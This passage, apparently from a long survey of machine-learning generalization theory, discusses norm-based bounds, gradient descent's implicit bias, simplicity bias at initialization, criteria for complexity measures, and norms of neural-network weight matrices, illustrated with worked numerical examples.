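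If we replace the training labels with fresh coin flips, the shared direction agrees with only about half of them, so it hardly helps. The learner has to fit each example through its own serial number, with a weight of ±1/√0.99 on each. The norm is then √(10,000/0.99), or about 100.5.

The table compares these fits with two bad fits to the true labels. The bounds treat each norm as a limit fixed in advance, with δ = 0.05.

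| Weight vector | Labels | Norm | Training error | True risk | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest with margin 1 | True | 9.95 | 0% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Serial numbers only | True | 100.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.02 |
| Serial numbers, with −10e₀ added | True | 201 | 0% | 100% | 4.04 |
| Shortest with margin 1 | Random | 100.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.02 |

All four vectors belong to the same class of linear predictors, which can fit any labeling of these 10,000 inputs. A bound based on the capacity of that class would be vacuous in every row. The norm bound is informative in the first row and vacuous in the others, where the true risk is high. Even in the first row it is loose, since it allows a 21% error rate for a predictor that makes no errors.

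The second and third rows show why the existence of a good predictor isn't enough. The serial-number vector fits the training labels perfectly but gives any new input a score of zero, because that input's serial number wasn't in the training set. The third vector reverses the shared direction but doubles the weights on the serial numbers, which outweigh the reversed direction on the training set, so it also fits the training labels. On new inputs only the reversed direction affects the score, so the predictor is always wrong. A learner that minimizes only training error could pick any of the three vectors.

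Structural risk minimization, which adds an explicit penalty to the training loss, also handles random labels differently from a rule that picks the shortest vector with a perfect fit. The training loss plus the penalty is about 2.0 for the vector that fits all the random labels and about 0.7 for 10e₀, which gets half of them wrong. Structural risk minimization therefore does not fit the random labels, and its high training error correctly indicates that it has learned nothing. The shortest-fit rule does fit them, so the only reason to doubt its result is the vector's norm of 100.

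### Explicit penalties and implicit bias

A penalty can replace a hard restriction in practice as well as in proofs. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of a high-degree polynomial with the penalty Σ γ^j w_j², where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1, so higher-order terms are penalized more heavily. If the data fall on a straight line, many polynomials of degree 15 fit them perfectly, but the penalized learner returns the line. In Wilson's tests on three regression problems of different complexity, with training sets of various sizes, the penalized polynomial always matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of degree 15.

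Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias and argues that restricting the class is unnecessary, and arguably undesirable. He also argues that Rademacher complexity can't explain why such flexible models succeed, since their ability to fit noise raises the complexity and weakens the bound. This second argument is correct for the full class F, but not for the restricted classes F_{μ,α}. Those classes are used only in the proof, and the learner can still choose any predictor in F.

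Linear regression is the clearest case of a preference that nobody put in. The loss is the squared difference between the score ⟨w, x⟩ and the label. Gradient descent starts from w = 0, and each step adds a multiple of

Σ (y_i − ⟨w, x_i⟩) x_i.

Every step is a weighted sum of training inputs, so w itself always remains such a sum. Suppose the steps converge to a perfect fit w. Any other perfect fit gives the same scores on the training inputs, so it equals w + v for some v orthogonal to all of them. Since w is a sum of training inputs, v is also orthogonal to w, and

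‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖².

Every other perfect fit therefore has a larger norm, so gradient descent has found the minimum-norm fit even though the loss contains no term for the norm. The argument also applies to stochastic gradient descent, whose steps are sums over some of the training inputs.

In the shared-direction example, gradient descent from zero reaches the vector of norm 9.95 when the labels are true. With the same small step size, the error on the true labels shrinks about 100 times as fast as the error on random ones, because all 10,000 examples change the weight on e₀ in the same direction, while only one example affects the weight on each serial number.

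Gradient descent's preference for short vectors depends on its starting point. From a starting vector w₀, it reaches the perfect fit closest to w₀, and any part of w₀ orthogonal to the training inputs stays in the result. If w₀ has large weights on unseen serial numbers, they will distort predictions on new inputs.

The implicit bias can also favour a different μ when the model is written differently, even if the set of available predictors stays the same. Neyshabur discusses a network with one hidden layer of linear units, which computes UVx for two weight matrices U and V and can represent the same predictors as a single matrix W = UV. By the argument above, training W directly from zero gives the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared entries in W. With U and V, the natural measure is the trace norm of W, which is half the sum of the squared entries of U and V for the factorization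 that makes this sum smallest. Neyshabur reports theoretical and empirical evidence from Gunasekar and colleagues that gradient descent on full-size factors reaches the solution of minimum trace norm if it starts close enough to zero and takes small enough steps.

These results do not apply directly to deep networks with nonlinear units. Sterkenburg and colleagues report two reasons that theorists give for studying linear models anyway. In some training regimes a linear model approximates a very large network well, and linear models can suggest hypotheses about more complex ones. It is still unclear which complexity measure, if any, gradient descent keeps low in an ordinary deep network.

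The evidence for ordinary networks is mostly experimental. Neyshabur trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, without explicit regularization. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, yet test error continued to fall as he added more. To test whether larger networks did better only because they could represent better predictors, he replaced all the labels with the predictions of a small trained network, which had only 4 hidden units for MNIST. A network of that size could represent the new labels exactly, but larger networks still had lower test error. Adding 5% random labels caused no significant overfitting, and a different optimizer, batch conjugate gradient, gave almost identical results.

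Neyshabur inferred that optimization led the networks to solutions of low complexity, but admitted that he did not know which notion of complexity was relevant. The experiments are good evidence that network size is not the relevant measure. They are weaker evidence that the optimizer causes the preference, because every network also had a particular architecture and random starting weights, which could also have contributed to it.

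### A bias that is there before training

Wilson disputes the role of the optimizer, citing two experiments. In the first, Geiping and colleagues trained large residual networks (deep networks with shortcut connections between layers) by gradient descent on the whole training set, and these did nearly as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. In the second, Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until they found a network with low training loss, and showed that such networks could generalize about as well as trained ones.

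The first experiment shows only that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent is unnecessary. Full gradient descent also has an implicit bias, as the linear case shows. Guess-and-check provides stronger evidence because it uses no gradient steps. However, it is feasible only for small problems, since the chance of fitting every example by luck drops quickly as the training set grows.

Wilson concludes that, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalize take up vastly more volume than those that don't. Neyshabur wrote nearly the opposite, that the vast majority of a large network's perfect fits "would horribly overfit". Both could be right if Neyshabur is counting functions and Wilson is measuring the volume of weights. Most functions that fit a training set generalize poorly, but a few that generalize well may take up most of the volume of weights that fit it.

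Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this in a system small enough to examine in detail, using functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 such functions. The researchers drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. They measured each function's complexity, K, with a Lempel–Ziv measure of how compressible its list of 128 answers is.

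The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a function picked at random is almost certainly complex. But in the network with the standard spread of starting weights, the probability of each function fell roughly as 2^−K. The two trends cancelled, so the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions by increasing the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8. This worked because their network used tanh units; ReLU networks barely respond to this change. Even then, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But complex functions outnumber simple ones by so much that the network mostly produced complex functions.

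They then trained both networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions that fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them uniformly at random does no better than chance. The strongly biased network generalized much better than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

Another of their experiments comes close to directly testing what the oracle inequality implies. They discarded every trained function whose K exceeded a cap, which turns the full class into a restricted class with K as the measure μ. With 100 training inputs and a cap below the target's complexity, the learners typically could not fit the data. All of them did best when the cap equalled the target's complexity. As the cap rose further, the uniform learner's error grew in proportion to it, but the error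 hardly changed for the strongly biased network, which rarely chose the more complex functions that the higher cap allowed.

Changing the spread of the starting weights also changes where training begins, so the optimizer might still be responsible for the difference. Mingard and colleagues checked this by predicting the complexity of the trained functions from the bias before training and the fit to the data, without modeling the optimizer. The predictions captured the main differences between the two networks, which is good evidence that much of the preference exists before training, at least in this system. Mingard and colleagues do not rule out that stochastic gradient descent adds useful biases of its own, and they expect such biases to matter for the further gains that make practical networks perform so well.

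They could not do the same calculation for images, but they found similar patterns. In fully connected networks trained on 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, weakening the bias raised the test error. On MNIST, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank when they corrupted 25% or 50% of the training labels, which makes the target more complex.

The oracle inequality requires only that the trained predictor have low complexity, under a measure for which low complexity bounds the generalization gap. The preference for low complexity can come from a penalty, from gradient descent or from the architecture.

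### Simple models and small classes

Sterkenburg and colleagues think that accounts like Wilson's and Mingard's leave a gap here. They say that researchers commonly identify an implicit bias, for example toward low norm or smooth functions, interpret it as a preference for simplicity, and then assume that simplicity is good for generalization. They object that the classical theorems do not support the last step, because those theorems give better guarantees for small classes even if the members are not simple, as in the arbitrary list of predictors. Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, add that explicit regularization, unlike VC dimension, uses a measure of the simplicity of a single hypothesis.

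The restricted class F_{μ,α} connects simple models with small classes, because once the class is proved to have low capacity, a low μ(f) bounds the generalization gap of f. For linear predictors, the norm bound proves that the class has low capacity.

A prior over predictors gives another. Assign each predictor in a countable class a probability P(f) before seeing the data, and let μ(f) = ln(1/P(f)). The probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most e^α predictors can have μ(f) ≤ α. A preference for probable predictors is automatically a preference for members of small classes. Giving each predictor its share P(f)δ of the failure probability leads to the bound that Wilson relies on, which for losses between 0 and 1 is

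L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + √( (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a predictor with prior probability 2^−1000 has a bound of 0.19 on the generalization gap. A predictor this probable can rarely fit random labels. Each predictor matches only one of the 2^10,000 binary labelings of the training inputs, and at most 2^9,990 predictors can have a prior probability of at least 2^−9,990, so they can perfectly fit at most one labeling in 1,024. At a probability of 2^−9,990, the bound is 0.59, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing. Wilson uses a prior that falls as 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the predictor, and this leads to bounds based on compressed file size.

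Sterkenburg and colleagues know of these results and reply that the norm in a norm bound only singles out a class, so the theorem is still about a collection of models. That is true, but they concede the main point, which is that a measured property of the trained model bounds that model's generalization gap. Their objection is much stronger when researchers call a trained network smooth or simple without showing that the set of equally smooth or simple networks has low capacity.

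Their second argument is that the simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it, because changing the encoding can greatly lengthen or shorten the description. If both languages are general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the model differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the languages, but that constant may be large compared with the sample.

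Norms have the same problem. Suppose someone records the shared coordinate of the earlier example in units 100 times as large, so that it is 0.001 instead of 0.1. The shortest vector that fits the true labels with margin 1 now has norm 100, almost the same as for random labels, and its bound is vacuous, although only the units have changed. The predictor still labels new inputs correctly, because its weight on e₀ is still positive. The example also shows that low complexity is sufficient for a small gap but not necessary.

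A bound that depends on the choice of language is still valid as long as we fix the units, encoding or prior in advance, as with the list of budgets. The choice of language determines which data sets have a low-complexity fit, and therefore where the bound is useful.

### A small gap and a low risk

Without further assumptions, μ guarantees only a bound on the gap. To conclude that a learner will have low risk, one also needs the first premise, that some predictor has both low complexity and few errors.

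No theorem can establish that premise for all problems. As Sterkenburg points out, the class of all two-label predictors on an infinite set of inputs is not a union of countably many classes of finite VC dimension. Any sequence of such classes therefore omits some predictors, and the guarantee does not cover a problem whose only good solutions are among those omitted. Mingard and colleagues similarly note that their own learners would all do equally badly on average over all possible targets.

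Even among the predictors that a sequence covers, a preference can improve or weaken the guarantee. Sterkenburg compares a learner that minimizes training error over all quadratic boundaries with one that gives equal weight to two classes, the linear boundaries and the full quadratic class. Splitting the weight adds ln 2 to the capacity term in the penalty for both classes, but the linear class has a lower VC dimension. The second learner therefore has a better guarantee if the best boundary is linear and a slightly worse one if it isn't, and the theory doesn't determine which case holds.

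One can, however, check the premise after training. If the trained predictor has low training error and low μ, the bound certifies a low risk, and the only assumption about the data is that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that bounds based on a prior are tight only when the models that fit the data are probable under that prior, which they call an assumption about the learning problem. This objection seems wrong when the goal is to certify a particular predictor, since one can calculate its prior probability. It is right when the goal is to explain why training keeps producing such predictors, or to predict that it will on the next problem. The low complexity of the fits to real photographs is due to the photographs and the networks, and the bound does not explain it.

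Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three explanations. The first is that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. The second is that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, although this applies less well to text scraped from the internet than to curated images. The third is structure specific to particular domains. Here they cite Batterman and Woodward, who attribute the success of deep networks on images to specific statistical regularities in real images, such as power-law scaling.

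Goldblum and colleagues find that both neural networks and real-world data are biased toward low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given output). Wilson, citing this work, argues that this shared bias is why a single model can do well on many kinds of problem. Mingard and colleagues similarly suspect that the success of networks across the sciences reflects something deep about the structure of nature.

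There is evidence that the match has limits. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues, who trace the simplicity bias to the ReLU function and find that ReLU networks are close to optimal for classifying images but not for other tasks, such as learning from tables. The bias may therefore make the first premise true for images but false for tables.

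## What makes a complexity measure a valid yardstick?

Neyshabur and colleagues set two independent conditions for a complexity measure μ to explain why trained networks do well on new data. A low value of μ must guarantee a small generalization gap, and the networks that people train in practice must have low values of μ.

If μ(f) is the position of f in the arbitrary list of predictors described earlier, the guarantee is good only for predictors near the top. A list of every setting of small Inception's 1,649,402 weights, at 32 bits per weight, has about 2^53,000,000 entries. For a network halfway down that list, the bound on the gap after 50,000 training images is about 19, although the gap can never exceed 1.

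The earlier measure, which is 0 for every predictor that fits the training data and 1 for all others, has the opposite fault. It assigns 0, its lowest value, even to networks that memorized random labels.

Some researchers don't require a complexity measure to provide a guarantee. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) counts any measurement of a network's structure as a complexity measure if it describes how well the network generalizes. It quotes an earlier definition under which lower complexity should "often" imply a smaller generalization gap. Such a measure may be useful for choosing between networks, but without a theorem, a low value doesn't guarantee that a particular network has a small gap.

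### The number of parameters

In many classes, the number of parameters is a good guide to capacity. For example, it takes 2d numbers to specify an axis-aligned box in d dimensions, and the VC dimension of the class of these boxes is also 2d (University of Washington exercise, 2026).

The sine curves show that this doesn't hold in general. Suppose the predictor is the sign of sin(cx), whose only parameter is c, and the inputs are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. For any choice of labels, a suitable c is 1 plus 10^i for each input 10^−i labeled −1, all multiplied by π. For the labels −1, +1, −1, this gives c = (1 + 10 + 1,000)π = 1,011π. The angles cx are then 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. Removing full turns of 2π leaves 1.1π, 0.11π and 1.011π, whose sines are negative, positive and negative, as required.

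The same construction works for any number of inputs. At the input 10^−j, the terms added for smaller inputs contribute only full turns, because all positive powers of ten are even. The terms for larger inputs, together with the initial 1, contribute a positive angle of less than π/9. The input's own term contributes π if its label is −1, which makes the sine negative. The class therefore shatters sets of any size, so its VC dimension is infinite. This holds even for inputs restricted to values between 0 and 2π, according to *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension*, a page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA.

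The trick stores the labels in the digits of c, so it needs unlimited precision. If c is a 32-bit number, the class has at most 2^32 predictors and can shatter at most 32 inputs. Neyshabur and colleagues note that for any model with finite-precision parameters, capacity is linear in the number of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude more generally from the sine curves that a set of parameters is one way of encoding a family of functions, and that there is no reason to expect it to reflect the family's flexibility better than other encodings do.

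A small parameter count guarantees low capacity for ReLU networks of a given depth, but the networks people use have far more weights than training examples, so the count is a poor yardstick for them.

### Capacity as a unit

Neyshabur and colleagues point out that any increasing transformation of μ gives an equivalent measure. The vectors with ‖w‖ ≤ 10 are the same as the vectors with ‖w‖² ≤ 100, so replacing the norm by its square changes the names of the budgets but not the restricted classes. A value twice as high therefore doesn't mean that a predictor is twice as complex. (The choice does matter to a learner that adds μ itself to the training loss, because the square penalizes long vectors more heavily.)

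Capacity expresses complexity as a number of examples. Under the earlier B² limit for linear predictors, a norm of 10 corresponds to 100 examples, and a norm of 20 corresponds to 400.

This unit also makes different measures comparable. In the earlier example with a million input coordinates, suppose the trained weight vector has a single nonzero weight of 2. Its Euclidean and absolute-value norms are both 2. The Euclidean norm gives a capacity of up to 4 million examples, which is worse than the 1 million from counting coordinates, while the absolute-value norm gives about 116.

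A value of μ is also meaningful only within a particular class, such as networks of one architecture and size. For example, a single linear unit with weight 6.3 and a chain of ten linear units, each with weight 2, both have a Euclidean weight norm of about √40, but the single unit multiplies its input by 6.3 while the chain multiplies it by 1,024.

Neyshabur and colleagues admit that their capacity measures provide "only a very crude yardstick". They leave open exactly how the generalization gap depends on capacity, so the measures can show whether one network should generalize better than another, but not that a network's gap is at most, say, five points. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) mainly tests measures by how well they rank pairs of networks, partly because applying an increasing transformation to a measure leaves its ranking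 unchanged.

### The scale of the outputs

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number c also multiplies its output by c. In a network with d layers and no bias terms (constants added to the weighted sums), dividing every weight by c therefore divides every score by c^d. The highest score remains the highest, so the network's labels and zero-one error stay the same. For example, halving the weights of a five-layer network halves its norm and divides its scores by 32. Repeating this can make the norm arbitrarily small. With the zero-one loss, a limit on the norm alone therefore does not exclude any classifier, as with linear predictors.

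Training tends to increase the norms of a network's weights. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. With two labels and a margin of γ, the loss is ln(1 + e^−γ). This is 0.31 for a margin of 1, 0.0067 for a margin of 5 and 0.000045 for a margin of 10, and it never reaches zero. Once every training example has a positive margin, scaling up all the scores lowers the loss, so the weights can grow without limit.

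Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that the norm at the end of training mostly indicates how far the optimization ran. They say that comparing the norms of networks trained with different optimizers is meaningless. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that several norms do keep drifting after the training error reaches zero.

The remedy is to compare the size of the weights with the size of the scores, usually by dividing a measure of weight size by the margin. Both must change by the same factor when the weights are rescaled. In the five-layer example, halving the weights divides both the margin and the product of the five layers' norms by 32, so their ratio doesn't change. Dividing the Euclidean norm of all the weights by the margin would not work, because halving the weights would raise that ratio by a factor of 16. The smallest margin can also depend on a single odd image, so Neyshabur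 and colleagues let a small fraction of the training examples, such as 5%, fall below the margin they use.

### Different weights, same function

Margins do not solve every problem of scale. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 does not change the function the network computes. But if the unit had one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, the sum of their squares rises from 2 to just over 10,000. The margin stays the same, so dividing by it cannot correct for the increase.

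Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, argue that the choice of parameters is arbitrary, so generalization can depend only on the function. They propose the Fisher–Rao norm, the root-mean-square rate at which the loss changes when all the weights grow in proportion. For a ReLU network with L hidden layers, no bias terms and a single output, and with the absolute difference |f(x) − y| as the loss, it equals

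(L + 1) √(E[f(x)²]).

This norm depends only on the depth and the function, so any two weight settings that compute the same function have the same norm. The Euclidean norm lacks this property, and so does the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along each path through the network. Rescaling a hidden unit doesn't change the path norm, because the factors cancel along each path. But adding two identical hidden units with outgoing weights of 5 and −5 raises the path norm without changing the output.

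This invariance does not guarantee a small generalization gap. If a network's output is always +1 or −1, the formula gives a Fisher–Rao norm of L + 1 whether the network learned a real pattern or memorized its training labels, so a limit on this norm alone can't separate the two cases. Liang and colleagues prove their bounds for deep linear networks and for smaller subsets of the networks with a low Fisher–Rao norm. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) argues that invariance should not decide which measure to use, and points out that the Fisher metric, the geometry behind this norm, is not the only invariant one.

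Many modern networks have normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. These layers can make a network scale-invariant, so that multiplying all its weights by the same positive number doesn't change its labels or scores. Zhang and Louis prove that one can train two such networks that compute the same function at every step while the weights of one grow exponentially relative to those of the other. The network with the larger weights needs an exponentially rising learning rate and an adjusted weight decay. With common settings, its weights can be about 150 times as large as the other network's after 10,000 steps. A measure that depends on the raw size of the weights would have very different values for the two networks, and dividing by the margin wouldn't help because their margins are identical.

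Zhang and Louis want new measures to be invariant to such changes. They accept that the optimizer affects which function a network learns, but think a measure should respond only to changes that affect that function. Stability alone is not enough, because the parameter count was perfectly stable in their tests but is the same for a network that generalizes and one that memorizes.

### What a measure should reproduce

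Neyshabur and colleagues list three observations that a measure should help explain. First, networks trained on true labels should have a much lower μ than networks trained on random labels. This difference should grow with the training set, because fitting each additional random label requires more capacity, while a network that has learned the real pattern needs little more. The shared-direction example behaves this way. When the number of examples rises from 10,000 to 20,000, the squared norm of the shortest fit to random labels rises from about 10,100 to 20,200, while for true labels it stays near 99.

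The second observation is that adding hidden units can lower the error on new data even after the network is large enough to fit the training set. The capacity should then fall as the network gets wider. A falling norm is not enough to show that capacity falls, because changing the width changes the model class, and some capacity formulas also contain the number of hidden units.

The third is that two training methods, such as stochastic gradient descent with small and with large batches, can reach zero training error with the same architecture and data but produce networks that generalize differently. Among such networks, those with lower μ should tend to have lower true risk.

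*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) sets five criteria for the bound itself. The table applies them to a bound based on parameter count and to error on held-out test data, for large networks with zero training error.

| Criterion | Parameter count | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|
| Is small, ideally below 100% | No | Yes |
| Changes with width and depth as the gap does | No | Yes |
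| Applies to the network as trained, without modification | Yes | Yes |
| Rises with the share of randomly flipped training labels | No | Yes |
| Falls with the size of the training set as fast as the gap does | Roughly | Yes |

Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no bound that met even the first four criteria together. They added the last criterion because replacing the parameter count with norms had made some bounds do worse on it.

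Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, give a broader list of seven criteria. A prediction of generalization error should be non-vacuous, change correctly with training set size, and reflect differences between data sets, architectures and optimizers. For example, a fixed network usually has a higher error on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, even when all the labels are correct. The prediction should also be quick to compute and backed by a theorem whose assumptions hold in practice. They accept that the priorities depend on the use. Someone choosing between architectures may need a fast calculation more than a proof, while someone deciding whether to collect more data needs a prediction that changes correctly with sample size.

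### Certificates and causes

Held-out error meets all five of Nagarajan and Kolter's criteria, but it does not explain generalization. A bound can therefore be correct, and even tight, without explaining why the error is low.

Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine. Suppose it returns a weight vector of norm 10 that gives all 10,000 training examples a margin of at least 1, with inputs of length at most 1. If the norm limit of 10 was fixed in advance, the earlier bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 21%. Dividing the weights by 100 reduces the norm to 0.1, and the same formula then gives 1.4%. But the predictor still labels every input as before, so its true error rate is unchanged. If that rate was 5%, the 1.4% figure is wrong.

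The theorem still holds. The 21% figure depended on margins of at least 1, but after the division they may be as small as 0.01. The training ramp loss can then be as high as 0.99, and adding it gives a valid but useless bound of about 100%. The earlier bound based on the ratio of the norm to the smallest margin remains correct, because rescaling doesn't change the ratio.

The low norm certifies low risk but does not cause it. Dziugaite and colleagues describe norms as a result of how the data and the algorithm interact. The algorithm returns a short vector when the data leave a wide gap between the two labels. Dividing the norm by the margin prevents the error above, but the resulting ratio does not cause low risk either. In the shared-direction example, changing only the units raised the ratio about tenfold.

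The best explanation also depends on what it has to cover. If a support vector machine has far more examples than input coordinates, the VC dimension is enough to explain its success, whichever perfect fit the algorithm picks. If it does equally well as the number of coordinates grows, the VC dimension can't explain that, but the margin may. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore don't expect any theory to hold under every possible intervention. They value bounds that rely on non-causal correlations if these hold over a stated range of conditions.

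Zhang and Louis make a similar criticism of a very tight bound that Lotfi and colleagues obtained by compressing the network. In their tests, most of the bound came from the training errors of the compressed network. The complexity term hardly changed with the size of the training set, so they doubt that the bound explains why the original network generalizes.

Held-out error is the extreme case of a certificate without an explanation. The predictor is fixed before anyone looks at the test set, so the bound needs no capacity term. With 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, the true risk is at most 1.2 percentage points above the test error. But Dziugaite and colleagues call held-out error "essentially silent" as a theory. The estimate depends on every detail of the trained weights and the data, so finding the effect of a wider network, a different optimizer or twice as many examples requires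 training and testing another network.

The VC dimension of the full class is at the other extreme. It needs almost no information about the data or training, but it gives vacuous bounds and wrong predictions about width and depth. Dziugaite and colleagues think a satisfactory theory has to lie between the two, using some properties of the data or the algorithm but giving up some precision to depend on fewer details.

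## How do norms and margins measure the complexity of a neural network?

For a linear predictor, the length of the weight vector divided by the margin gives a capacity that doesn't depend on the number of weights. A neural network has a matrix of weights for each layer, and researchers have proposed several ways to reduce these matrices to a single number. The choice affects how the capacity depends on the network's width (the number of units in a layer) and depth.

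### Norms of matrices and of paths

Let W_i be the weight matrix of layer i, with one row for each unit's incoming weights. A ReLU network with d layers and no bias terms computes

f(x) = W_d ReLU(W_{d−1} … ReLU(W_1 x)).

The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F of a layer's weight matrix W is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can multiply the length of a vector. It is never larger than the Frobenius norm and can be much smaller. For example, the identity matrix with 100 rows leaves every vector unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1, but its Frobenius norm is 10. Multiplying the norms of the layers gives a measure for the whole network.

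A path norm depends on the product of the weights along each path from an input to an output. The ℓ₁ path norm is the sum of the absolute values of these products, and the ℓ₂ path norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. A deep network has too many paths to list, but if one replaces every weight with its absolute value, removes the ReLUs and feeds in a vector of ones, the output is the ℓ₁ path norm. Squaring the weights instead gives the square of the ℓ₂ path norm.

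For example, the network with weights W₁ = diag(2, 1) and W₂ = (1, 1) computes ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₂). The squared Frobenius norms of the two matrices are 5 and 2, with product 10, and their squared spectral norms are 4 and 2, with product 8. Two paths from input to output have nonzero weight products, which are 2 and 1. The squared ℓ₁ path norm is (2 + 1)² = 9, and the squared ℓ₂ path norm is 4 + 1 = 5.

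Multiplying the first hidden unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 gives W₁ = diag(20, 1) and W₂ = (0.1, 1). The network still computes the same function.

| Squared measure | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms | 10 | 405 |
| Product of spectral norms | 8 | 404 |
| ℓ₁ path norm | 9 | 9 |
| ℓ₂ path norm | 5 | 5 |

A bound that holds for all weight settings holds for both of these, so one may use whichever gives the lower value. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, define the complexity of a function this way, as the smallest value over all weights that compute it. In the example, the smallest product of squared Frobenius norms is 9, which the weights W₁ = diag(√2, 1) and W₂ = (√2, 1) achieve.

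It is no coincidence that this equals the squared ℓ₁ path norm. Suppose a two-layer network has one output, and hidden unit j has incoming weight vector w_j and outgoing weight v_j. They proved that the smallest sum of squared weights that computes the same function is twice the smallest value of

Σ |v_j| ‖w_j‖.

This is also a kind of path norm, and it equals 3 in the example. Weight decay on a two-layer ReLU network therefore amounts to penalizing a path norm.

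### The size of the weights instead of their number

In 1996, Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, proved a bound in which the number of hidden units does not appear. He studied sigmoid units, whose output levels off when the weighted sum is very high or very low. For each unit, he limited the sum of the absolute values of the incoming weights to A. With ℓ layers, n input coordinates and a constant c, the error rate converges to an estimate based on the training margins at the rate

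(cA)^{ℓ(ℓ+1)/2} √(ln n / m),

ignoring other logarithmic factors.

Bartlett used the fat-shattering dimension, which counts only labelings that the class can produce with a margin of at least γ. VC dimension could not have given this result, because it is infinite for two-layer networks with unlimited units, even if their weights are small. He suggested that small weights might explain why networks did well with far fewer training examples than weights, and he saw the result as support for weight decay and early stopping. However, the bound grows quickly with depth. For A = 2, c = 1 and five layers, the first factor is 2^15, or 32,768, and the number of examples needed grows as the square of that factor, which is about a billion.

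Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro extended this approach to ReLU networks and to a family of norms. They take a p-norm of each unit's incoming weights and then a q-norm over the units in a layer. The Frobenius norm has p = q = 2, and the ℓ₁ path norm corresponds to p = 1 and q = ∞.

The Rademacher complexity of these classes typically has the form √(C/m), where C is the capacity at a margin of 1. At a margin of γ, the capacity is C/γ². Neyshabur and colleagues list the capacities for the four measures, and the table applies them to the small network, leaving out the size of the inputs. In general, the width factor is the product of the layer widths h₁h₂…h_d, and the depth factor is 4^d.

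| Measure | Squared norm | Width factor | Depth factor | Capacity times γ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms | 10 | none | 16 | 160 |
| ℓ₁ path norm | 9 | none | 16 | 144 |
| ℓ₂ path norm | 5 | 2 | 16 | 160 |
| Product of spectral norms | 8 | 2 | 16 | 256 |

The last column doesn't rank the measures, because the ℓ₁ path bound limits the largest input coordinate while the Frobenius bound limits the Euclidean length of the input. The spectral row follows from the Frobenius row, since ‖W‖_F² is at most the number of rows times ‖W‖₂². (Neyshabur and colleagues leave the factor of 4^d out of their spectral formula, but this derivation brings it in.)

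The ℓ₂ path norm needs a width factor because copying hidden units can shrink the norm without changing the function. If we replace each hidden unit in the small network with 100 copies and divide the outgoing weights by 100, the function and the ℓ₁ path norm stay the same, but the squared ℓ₂ path norm falls from 5 to 0.05. The width factor rises from 2 to 200, which exactly cancels the fall. Without it, a limit on the ℓ₂ path norm would not exclude any function, because enough copies could bring any network's norm close to zero. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro use the same copying argument to show when a width factor is unavoidable. Their bound does not depend on width if 1/p + 1/q is at least 1, which is true of the Frobenius norm and the ℓ₁ path norm.

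The ℓ₁ path norm has a different weakness, in that sharing features doesn't reduce it. A hidden unit that feeds ten later units adds as much to the norm as ten separate copies, each feeding one. Yet feature sharing is one of the main reasons people expect deep networks to work well.

### Why the norms multiply

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro prove their bound by removing one layer at a time. They limit the Frobenius norm of layer i to M_i. The last layer, layer d, is a linear predictor whose inputs are the outputs of the layer below. As in the linear case, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound of M_d times the average length of a signed sum of those outputs.

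Removing the ReLU costs at most a factor of 2. The layer below can then lengthen the signed sum by at most M_{d−1}. For the Frobenius norm, the longest sum occurs when a single hidden unit has the layer's entire norm and the others have none, so additional units don't help and the width never appears. Repeating these steps down to the inputs, whose signed sum has an average length of at most B/√m after division by m, gives

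R_m ≤ 2^{d−1} · M₁M₂…M_d · B/√m,

where B is the largest input length.

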